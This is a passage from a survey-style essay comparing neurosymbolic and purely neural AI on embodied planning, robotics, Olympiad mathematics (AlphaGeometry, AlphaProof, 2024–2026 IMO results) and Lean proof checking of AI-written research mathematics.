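A household is harder to describe in PDDL than a tower of blocks because the robot first has to find out what is there. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a model that accepts images first explores a simulated home, looks for the objects the goal requires, and records facts such as an apple being inside the fridge. A language model then writes a plan under PDDL rules. At each point, the system works out which actions are possible and allows only tokens that continue the name of one of them. It also searches over possible plans with almost the same formula as AlphaZero, using the language model's next-token probabilities in place of the move probabilities from AlphaZero's network.

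An ablation on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, separated the contributions of the rules and the search. All four versions started from the same recorded facts.

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rules nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Rules only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Rules and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

VirtualHome's tasks are shorter, and adding either the rules or search is enough. ALFWorld's plans involve more objects and run to as many as 30 actions, and there the two help mainly in combination. The rules exclude impossible steps but don't show which of the possible ones lead to the goal. Search looks for a path to the goal, but without the rules much of it covers impossible steps.

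Albinhassan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. When the smallest Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, chose each action directly from the camera image, it succeeded on 5.5% of VirtualHome tasks, while the full neurosymbolic system built on the same model succeeded on 94.5%. At 27 billion parameters, the figures were 62.5% and 99.0%, so the neurosymbolic system's lead shrank from 89 points to under 37. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, choosing actions directly, reached 91.0%. On ALFWorld, the lead shrank less, from about 89 points to 69, and Gemini 3 Flash reached only 50.8%. Some of the narrowing is unavoidable, because a system that starts at 94.5% has little room to improve. But the direct models were improving quickly, and the study did not test one as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

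The simulators carry out commands such as opening a fridge without error, so the study did not test the movement errors that largely decided the three-block result at Tufts. The benchmarks also supplied each goal in symbolic form, which a person in a real kitchen would not do. Plans are guaranteed to be executable only if the rules are accurate and the system has identified the objects correctly. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the system missed something during exploration, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop.

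### Real arms and a robot dog

On physical robots, the symbolic plan has proved most useful as a list of expected effects to check. In *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model translates an instruction into a PDDL problem, using a domain file prepared in advance, and passes it to a classical planner. After each action, the model looks at a new image to see whether the expected effect has occurred. In one test, a person took the second of three fruits out of the gripper and put it back on the table. Two other versions of the system, one that planned directly without PDDL and one that followed a PDDL plan without checking, carried on as if nothing had happened. These two versions performed about equally well. The full system detected the missing fruit, made a new plan and finished the task.

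Sorting three fruits hardly needs a planner, so this experiment could not have shown much benefit from planning. It does show why the effects in a PDDL action are useful: they specify what the camera image should show after the action. Checking them depends on the model interpreting the image correctly. In a separate sorting test, systems built on GPT-5.2 almost never succeeded, mainly because the model misjudged the scene, for example by reporting an empty gripper after a successful grasp. Three objects require six checks, so even a model that is right 90% of the time gets all six right only 53% of the time.

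Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LiLo-VLA*, tried to reduce the movement errors. They used a classical motion planner, which computes a path that avoids collisions, to bring the arm close to each object, and a VLA for the short phase of contact. The VLA received only the wrist camera's view, with other objects masked out. After a failure, the system moved the arm back to a good starting position and tried again. Across 21 simulated tasks, some with 16 steps, it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 28% for π0.5, the successor to π0. On eight tasks with a real arm, it succeeded 85% of the time.

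LiLo-VLA received its sequence of steps in advance, so its results don't show whether a planner chooses steps better than a network. In the longest tasks, the competing VLAs also received their instructions one step at a time, as the guided VLA at Tufts did, but they still struggled. The gain came from using hand-designed geometry for the part of the movement that people can calculate exactly, so the network only had to handle contact.

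The strongest evidence for the other side comes from general models that improved without any robot-specific symbolic part. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the company's experiments with a four-legged robot in the newsletter *Import AI 466* (2026). In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks by itself, and people working with Claude needed 181 minutes to complete the set. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes. Clark credits the improvement to scaling up a general-purpose model.

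The experiment compared one company's models with their predecessors and with people. It included no system with a planner, so it cannot show whether a hybrid built on Opus 4.7 would have completed the last task, or whether one built on Opus 4.1 could have done the others nine months earlier.

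## Olympiad mathematics from AlphaGeometry to general language models

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school pupils write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. The problems are new every year but the marking scheme stays the same, so the contest can be used to compare generations of systems, a comparison the robot studies lacked. In 2024, two neurosymbolic systems from DeepMind together scored 28 points. In 2025, two language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose each scored 35, and in 2026 several scored 42.

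### Adding a point to a triangle

AlphaGeometry, the earlier of DeepMind's Olympiad systems, handles only plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the task of proving that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

A symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" until it proves the goal or runs out of new conclusions. On this problem, it soon runs out without proving the goal. A language model is then given the problem and proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC. The engine resumes with the added facts that BD = DC and D lies on line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = CD, and the shared side AD), so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. If the engine had got stuck again, the model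 would have proposed another point, for up to 16 rounds.

Mathematicians call D an auxiliary construction. The engine's rules only relate points already in the diagram, and one could add infinitely many others, so the hard part is choosing which point to add.

The engine is hand-written and has two parts. The first applies geometric rules that Shang-Ching Chou and others had compiled decades earlier. The second, which DeepMind added, does algebra. It writes every known equality between angles, lengths or ratios as a linear equation and derives new equalities from them. From *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, for example, it finds that *a* + *c* equals both 2*b* and 2*d*, so *b* = *d*. Unlike a SAT solver, this engine contains much of what people know about one subject, which makes it a fair test of Sutton's argument.

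The language model, by contrast, learned without any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Sometimes the proof that two lines were perpendicular used points that the statement itself did not need. The program then moved those points from the problem into the proof as auxiliary constructions, and the language model learned to supply them, which the engine could not do. Running this process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours produced 100 million distinct theorems, of which 9 million needed at least one auxiliary construction.

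### What each part contributed

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000, all those that their formal language could express. The geometric rules alone solved 7, and adding the algebra brought the engine to 14. They then tried three ways of suggesting points to the engine. GPT-4, which solved none of the problems without the engine, raised the score to 15. Heuristics written by experts, such as extending a segment to twice its length when two equal segments meet at a right angle, raised it to 18, with 250 processes working in parallel for an hour and a half. The trained language model raised it to 25. They estimated that an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9.

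The engine alone solved 14 problems, and the network added 11, seven more than the heuristics added. The network's contribution grew slowly with search width, and the system still solved 21 problems with a search one sixty-fourth as wide. It also solved 21 with a fifth of the training data.

This looks like the bitter lesson applying within a hybrid system, with learned suggestions replacing hand-written ones. Later work on the same 30 problems complicated that interpretation.

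### An algebraic method from 1978

Trinh and colleagues reported that the best earlier program, which used a method by the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün, had solved 10 of the 30 problems. Wu's method turns the whole problem into polynomials without using geometric insight. In the triangle above, B can be placed at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*).

- AB = AC becomes *c*(2*x* − *c*) = 0.
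- Equal angles at B and C become *y*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0.

Multiplying the second expression by *c* gives −*y* times the first. So whenever the first is zero, the second is too, provided that *c* is not zero, which means that B and C are different points. The proof needs no midpoint. Wu's procedure does this for any number of variables and produces the side conditions itself, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and the resulting proofs are hard for people to read.

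Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retested Wu's method on an ordinary laptop. It solved 15 of the 30 problems, all but one of them within five seconds, although the software they used could not express four of the 30. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, and accepting a solution from either, solved 21 problems without a neural network, four fewer than AlphaGeometry. Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, so the two together solved 27.

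### AlphaGeometry 2 and the limits of its language

DeepMind improved nearly every part of the system for its second version, as Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. On a set of hard problems, the new engine finished its deductions in 3.4 seconds on average, down from about 20 minutes. DeepMind built the new language model on Gemini and trained it on 300 million synthetic theorems. The new system also ran several searches at once, which shared the facts they had proved.

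The researchers also expanded the formal language to describe moving points and sums of angles, which raised its coverage of IMO geometry problems from 66% to 88%. The test now included every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, split into 50 statements. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, compared with 27 for the first version, 16 for the new engine alone and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. It also solved all 30 problems in the old set. OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model trained to reason at length solved none in either set.

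Six of the eight failures were problems that the language still could not express, such as those involving inequalities or an unspecified number of points. A better network could not solve these, so the hand-written language capped the score at 44 of 50. This is the plateau Sutton describes, and only more human work on the language could raise the cap.

Chervonyi and colleagues trained their language models on complete proofs, although their system used only the points the models suggested. The models turned out to be quite good at writing whole proofs alone. Chervonyi and colleagues take this as a sign that language models might come to work without tools such as a symbolic engine.

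### Removing the network

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead removed the neural network. They rebuilt the engine to run about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, added points at random, and solved 25 of the original 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28. It calculates coordinates to find points in special positions, such as where three lines meet or where a midpoint happens to fall on a circle, and prefers those. HAGeo made at most 4,096 attempts per problem, while AlphaGeometry's settings allowed up to about 262,000 (512 × 32 × 16).

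| System | Neural network | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | No | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (AlphaGeometry's engine) | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, retested in 2024 | No | 15 |
| Engine with GPT-4's suggestions | Yes | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | No | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 |
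| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

Duan and colleagues think AlphaGeometry's true score is 24, because its published proof of a 2020 problem assumes, without justification, that three points lie on a line. The symbolic engine was supposed to make such errors impossible. But a symbolic component guarantees its output only if its code is correct, and this engine was a large program that its developers wrote for speed.

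They also built a harder test of 409 problems and gave every system the same 64-core machine, plus a graphics card for AlphaGeometry's network. AlphaGeometry, with its search reduced to fit this hardware, solved 43%, adding points at random solved 50%, and HAGeo solved 64%. On the 65 problems that people rated hardest, HAGeo solved six and AlphaGeometry two. The first AlphaGeometry's strength clearly did not come from its trained network, since a fast engine making many guesses did as well, though that engine searched over rules that people wrote.

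### AlphaProof: a game whose referee is a proof checker

DeepMind built AlphaProof for Olympiad problems outside geometry, which are the majority. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system treats proof as AlphaZero treats chess. The position is a list, written in Lean, of what has been assumed or proved and what remains to be shown. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes this list. For example, in a proof that there is always a prime larger than *n*, one tactic introduces the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new position, or an error if the step is not legal.

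Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. Some tactics split a goal into parts that must all be proved, and the position gets the score of the part with the longest proof. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs five, the position is worth −5 rather than −8. This rewards the program for splitting problems evenly. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try.

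Unlike a chess program, which always starts from the same position, a prover needs many different problems to practise on, and people had written few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were presumably inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn by proving or refuting a mistranslated statement, using Lean's proof checking as feedback. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's chips for 20 days.

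Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, AlphaProof started with a network that had been trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and trained to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs maintained by volunteers. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. It generated variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, trained on those, and returned to the original once it had improved.

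Hubert and colleagues measured how the score rose with computation on past IMO problems other than geometry.

| Computation per problem | Solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 58.3% |

These figures let us estimate the slope from the toy model in the opening section. Each tenfold increase in computation added between 4 and 5 percentage points, with no sign of a plateau, so AlphaProof is not the kind of hybrid that stops improving. But it improved slowly, and at the same rate it would need about nine more tenfold increases to solve every problem, though a better-trained network would need fewer.

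### The 2024 contest

Google DeepMind ran both systems on the 2024 problems. Its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 points, one short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the problems, marked the solutions.

Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems started. Four of the five problems outside geometry asked for an answer as well as a proof, in the style of "find all functions such that...", and a Lean statement has to include the answer. Hubert and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python, to propose hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

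AlphaProof then solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants had solved. Each took two to three days of training on variants. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. This fits AlphaProof's record on past papers, where it solved over 70% of the problems in algebra and in number theory but only 20% in combinatorics.

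In the same announcement, DeepMind said it had also tried a Gemini system that reasoned in ordinary language and needed no translation. The company gave no score for the system and said only that the results "showed great promise".

### 2025: gold in plain language

A year later that approach reached the gold-medal standard. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) report that Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. It used Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. The model read the official problem text and wrote its proofs in prose within the time limit. IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the same standard they apply to students.

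OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or any tools, and that 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold that year. OpenAI had not entered the official process. Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to mark each proof independently and counted only unanimous verdicts. This grading was weaker than Google's, though nobody has shown a fault in the proofs.

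The field changed so quickly that Hubert and colleagues' AlphaProof paper, published in November 2025, still describes the IMO as out of reach for language models, four months after two of them had reached gold-medal level.

Formal systems also improved in 2025. ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in Lean, had solved four of the six problems by the organisers' deadline and a fifth afterwards, and the startup Harmonic announced Lean proofs of five. HAGeo solved the geometry problems of both 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each on ordinary processors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nvidia's Nemotron models for the contest, credits the growth of formal provers to exact checking, which let developers generate large amounts of training data and search widely. The best formal systems stayed close to the language models in points. They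 lost their lead because the language models no longer needed anyone to translate the problems into formal language, and could do geometry and algebra with the same network.

### 2026: full marks

At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, seven of 666 contestants earned a perfect score of 42, and two Chinese companies announced that their models had too. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the result for dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). An AFP story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also reported the result for Huawei's system Celia. Companies received the problems after the pupils had sat the exam and had a fixed time to answer. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions.

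Anthropic ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 and described the method in more detail than its rivals did. According to the *System Card* (2026), the model received each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof, and it had no tools or harness. Anthropic asked for four independent solutions to each problem, each limited to 256,000 tokens. One of the 24 attempts reached this limit, and Anthropic ran it again with the model set to reason less.

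Grading a proof is harder than checking an answer. A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic's staff compared it with published solutions. Three models then judged each proof separately, and a proof counted only if all three accepted it. They accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Claude models, which might miss the same errors as Opus 5, so Anthropic also had human experts mark one solution per problem, chosen in advance. The experts gave each of these seven points out of seven. Opus 5's training data ended in May 2026 and the contest was in July, so it cannot have memorised the solutions.

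Twenty-four correct proofs out of 24 is strong evidence, but it does not show that the model never fails. A model that solved each problem 88% of the time would still get all 24 right about one time in 20, and would get a perfect score on a single exam paper slightly less than half the time.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, ran the 2026 problems through four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and said that all of them scored 42, the maximum. Axiom Math is a startup known for a prover that works in Lean, so a formal system may also have achieved a perfect score, but AFP did not report which of the company's systems Das used or who marked the proofs. Das concluded that AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". The contest has become too easy to separate the approaches, since a hybrid cannot score more than 42 either.

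### Why the language models caught up

No laboratory has published an ablation that tests one strong model on the same Olympiad problems, using the same amount of compute, with and without Lean, so explanations of the 2025 results rest on what the companies chose to disclose.

More computation probably contributed. Exploring many solutions in parallel is a kind of search, and it uses more chips. The limit of four and a half hours restricts how long a system may run but not how many machines it may use, so DeepMind's move from three days to a few hours may reflect greater efficiency, more hardware working at once, or both. Neither company has said how much computation its model used in the exam.

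Luong and Lockhart put more weight on training, and say they used new reinforcement learning techniques on data about multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. AlphaProof used Lean, which does this exactly, but no equivalent exists for proofs in prose, and Hubert and colleagues call checking informal reasoning an open research challenge. DeepMind evidently found a method that worked well enough, and it may be the most important thing the company has not disclosed.

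Formal systems may also have helped train the 2025 Gemini model. Its "theorem-proving data" could include Lean proofs, prose versions of Lean-checked proofs, or synthetic geometry from AlphaGeometry's engine. The model's key contributors included Trieu Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi, who had worked on AlphaGeometry, and Miklós Horváth and Goran Žužić, who had worked on AlphaProof. This overlap suggests shared expertise but does not show that the projects shared data. Training on symbolic output is still plausible, because AlphaGeometry 2's language models had already learned from the engine's output to write whole proofs. If Gemini learned this way, the symbolic component would have been used in training but not when the model solved problems, like a logical rule in a training loss.

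The published descriptions are not enough to establish this or rule it out. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct, but Google notes on its page that the review did not cover the system, process or model. Anthropic says only that it trained Opus 5 on a proprietary mix of public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

In 2025, DeepMind gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions and some general tips on how to approach IMO problems. These few pages of advice were a much lighter form of human knowledge than the symbolic engine AlphaGeometry had needed. Anthropic mentions no such help in its instructions to Opus 5 in 2026. Comparing two companies' models is not a controlled test, but the trend toward less hand-written knowledge is what Sutton would expect.

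### Two readings of the same systems

Belle and Marcus use the DeepMind systems as their main example of neurosymbolic success. They quote DeepMind's own description of AlphaGeometry as neurosymbolic, compare its two halves to fast and slow thinking, and say that AlphaProof appears to have a similar structure. They conclude that these systems "demonstrate the viability and effectiveness of neuro-symbolic approaches". This was right in 2024, when AlphaGeometry could not do without its symbolic engine and nobody had published a comparable score for a language model working in prose.

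But the case studies in Belle and Marcus's 2026 paper stop at the 2024 contest, and by the time it came out DeepMind had described its own work differently. Luong and Lockhart list the drawbacks of the 2024 system, in which experts had to translate the problems into languages such as Lean, translate the proofs back, and wait for days. They describe working "end-to-end in natural language" as the advance. Their account presents the formal language, which Belle and Marcus consider the source of the system's strength, as the bottleneck.

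Belle and Marcus could reply that developers do not always acknowledge the symbolic tools that language models use, so people credit the network with reasoning it cannot do alone. They make this point about code interpreters, and it does not apply to an exam that OpenAI's model and Opus 5 sat without tools. It could apply to training if the laboratories used Lean to produce or filter their data, but that would show only that symbolic systems are useful for teaching a network. Results from 2025 refuted the stronger claim that a network needs a symbolic system alongside it to reason at this level.

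When DeepMind announced its 2025 result, it said that it was continuing work on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and predicted that mathematicians will value agents that combine fluent language with proofs a machine can verify. Machine verification left human markers less to check at the 2024 Olympiad. Lean had already checked every step of AlphaProof's solutions, so the markers only had to confirm that the formal statements matched the questions. IMO coordinators, former medallists or a panel of other models had to check the prose proofs of 2025 and 2026, because the systems that wrote them could not certify that they were correct.

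## Proof checkers and AI-written research mathematics

Markers can read every script from an Olympiad because it has only six problems, all with known solutions. Research mathematics has no marking scheme, and language models now write it faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker such as Lean can decide whether a finished proof is valid without having to find it, whereas the Hanoi robot's planner and AlphaGeometry's engine had to produce at least part of the answer.

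### What Lean's kernel checks

Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and then spent years having the proof formalised.

Lean rests on type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type it should have, which compilers for ordinary programming languages do all the time. Here is a small example:

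```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The letter *h* stands for a proof of "P and Q". Its first half, `h.1`, is a proof of P, and its second half, `h.2`, is a proof of Q. Putting `h.2` before `h.1` gives a proof of "Q and P". If the halves were in their original order, there would be a proof of P where the theorem requires a proof of Q, and Lean would report an error.

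The kernel is the small part of Lean that makes this comparison. The tactics that AlphaProof chose between, and any other software that people or models add, run outside the kernel and only build the expression. If a bug in one of these programs produces a bad expression, the kernel rejects it, so users need to trust only the kernel. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program.

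The kernel takes only an expression and a type as input, so it checks a proof from a large, opaque neural network the same way it checks one from a student or a program that generates random text. AlphaGeometry's engine could not provide this check, as the gap in its proof of a 2020 problem showed.

### When the checker is wrong

Even a small kernel can have bugs. The serious ones are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. A single soundness bug can make every statement provable, because in logic any statement follows from a false one.

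Lean's developers fixed two bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel to exploit it, and comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, was immune. The other bug was more serious. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one always leads to 1. The disproof had no visible gaps, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the official account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

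A proof exploiting this bug could get past even comparator. A separate checker called nanoda did not have the bug, but according to the notes from Lean (2026), Kumar had shown how to write a proof that exploited both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The nanoda bug had also been fixed by then.

The claim that a proof's author doesn't matter holds only if the kernel is correct. If the kernel has a bug that lets invalid proofs through, a stronger model is more likely to find it, and training that rewards accepted proofs would reinforce those proofs. But the repair is permanent, and once the developers have made it, anyone can recheck the old proofs with the new kernel, which takes only computer time.

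### What the checker cannot check

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. Whether the formal statement means what its author intended is a separate matter, and it is easy to get wrong. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction on them has to return a natural number, so it stops at zero: 0 − 1 is 0. As a result, Lean accepts this:

```
theorem strange : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
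```

The theorem states that there is a natural number *n* with *n* − 1 = *n*. The proof takes *n* = 0 and has Lean calculate both sides. The statement is false in ordinary arithmetic, but the kernel is working correctly, because Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers to give 0 when the ordinary result would be negative. The same convention can make a true statement false. In ordinary arithmetic *a* − *b* + *b* always equals *a*, but in Lean's natural numbers 0 − 1 + 1 is 1.

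Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean for years, gives a more famous case in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This statement compiles, but it is false, because *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

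That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will ever prove the statement and the failure will lead someone to recheck it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose a slip elsewhere in the file added the condition *n* < 3. No number is both at least 3 and less than 3, so the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

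An expert can catch such errors by reading two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. The startup Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement imports over 250,000 lines of model-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions.

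Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is largely convincing, because if a definition of one of the exceptional groups were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad, which would let in too many groups and make the theorem weaker and easier to prove. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines, though they are only about 2% of the code that the statement depends on.

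### The October manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used the same construction. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Some changes repaired proofs or corrected statements, and one only updated an old citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

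Lean would surely have caught the mistake if someone had formalised the full argument, because type checking rejects sign errors. But the episode is nearly worthless as a measure of how many errors formalisation catches. The three withdrawals share a cause, so they count as one error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of landing among them. A list of withdrawals also omits mistakes that the model found and corrected while writing the Lean code. Measuring the effect would require checking the same manuscripts with and without Lean and counting the errors that only Lean revealed.

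Having Lean code also does not mean that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Buzzard counted 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and had warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, 2026, in *OpenAI Math*).

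### VP ≠ VNP

The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a more favorable case for the proof checker. The problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, is whether computing certain sums over a huge number of cases requires a huge number of additions and multiplications. It is an algebraic version of the P versus NP question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

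The standard example compares two formulas for a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. Each way of choosing one number from each row, without using any column twice, gives a product of the chosen numbers. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products carry a minus sign. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works out a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make large determinants quick to compute. Nobody had found such a shortcut for the permanent or proved that none existed.

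On 23 November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the result and wrote both the 70-page paper and a Lean version of about 73,000 lines, and that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Less than four hours later, OpenAI published its own proof with about 440,000 lines of Lean, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and that Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. P ≠ NP remains open. The new theorem covers only addition and multiplication, whereas ordinary computers can also manipulate the individual bits of a number.

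Anthropic's paper proves the result "over every field", meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. That phrase needs care in a formal statement. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, minus one equals one, so the signs make no difference and the permanent is the same as the determinant. "The permanent is hard over every field" would therefore be false, and 新智元 notes that the proof needs a different polynomial for this case. Somebody who wants to rely on the theorem has to read how the Lean code defines a circuit, its size and the classes VP and VNP, but can skip nearly all of the rest.

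### Models do the formalising

Two years earlier, experts had translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand. By Hales's account, formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines.

Twenty work-years for 500,000 lines is 25,000 lines per person per year, and at that rate the Fermat proof would have taken one person 520 years. But this comparison overstates the model's advantage, because lines of code are a poor measure of work. The startup Math Inc. formalised a result on packing spheres in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, which were later pruned to 200,000. One of the two VP ≠ VNP proofs is six times as long as the other.

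Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had been formalising a more modern proof of Fermat's theorem, while Anthropic's model followed an exposition from 1995. Anthropic asked him to look at the code, but his computer ran out of memory while compiling it. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Anyone can run the checker in principle, but this is less useful if few people own a computer big enough to do so.

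The monetary cost of formalisation is harder to determine. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results, each with a Lean proof. Finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens at the prices of its Sol model, according to an announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model that found the solutions later formalised them, but the $2,000 does not include that step. The price must have fallen a lot, though, because individual mathematicians now formalise their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) gives instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

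### Learned graders

Instead of a formal checker, another model can read the proof in prose and judge whether it is correct. This is cheaper, needs no formal statement, and works in areas where Mathlib lacks the definitions. But the model sometimes accepts a wrong proof, and how much this matters depends on how often the prover is right.

Take a grader that accepts every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones, and give it 1,000 attempts.

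- If 500 attempts are correct, it accepts those and 25 wrong ones, so 5% of the accepted proofs are wrong.
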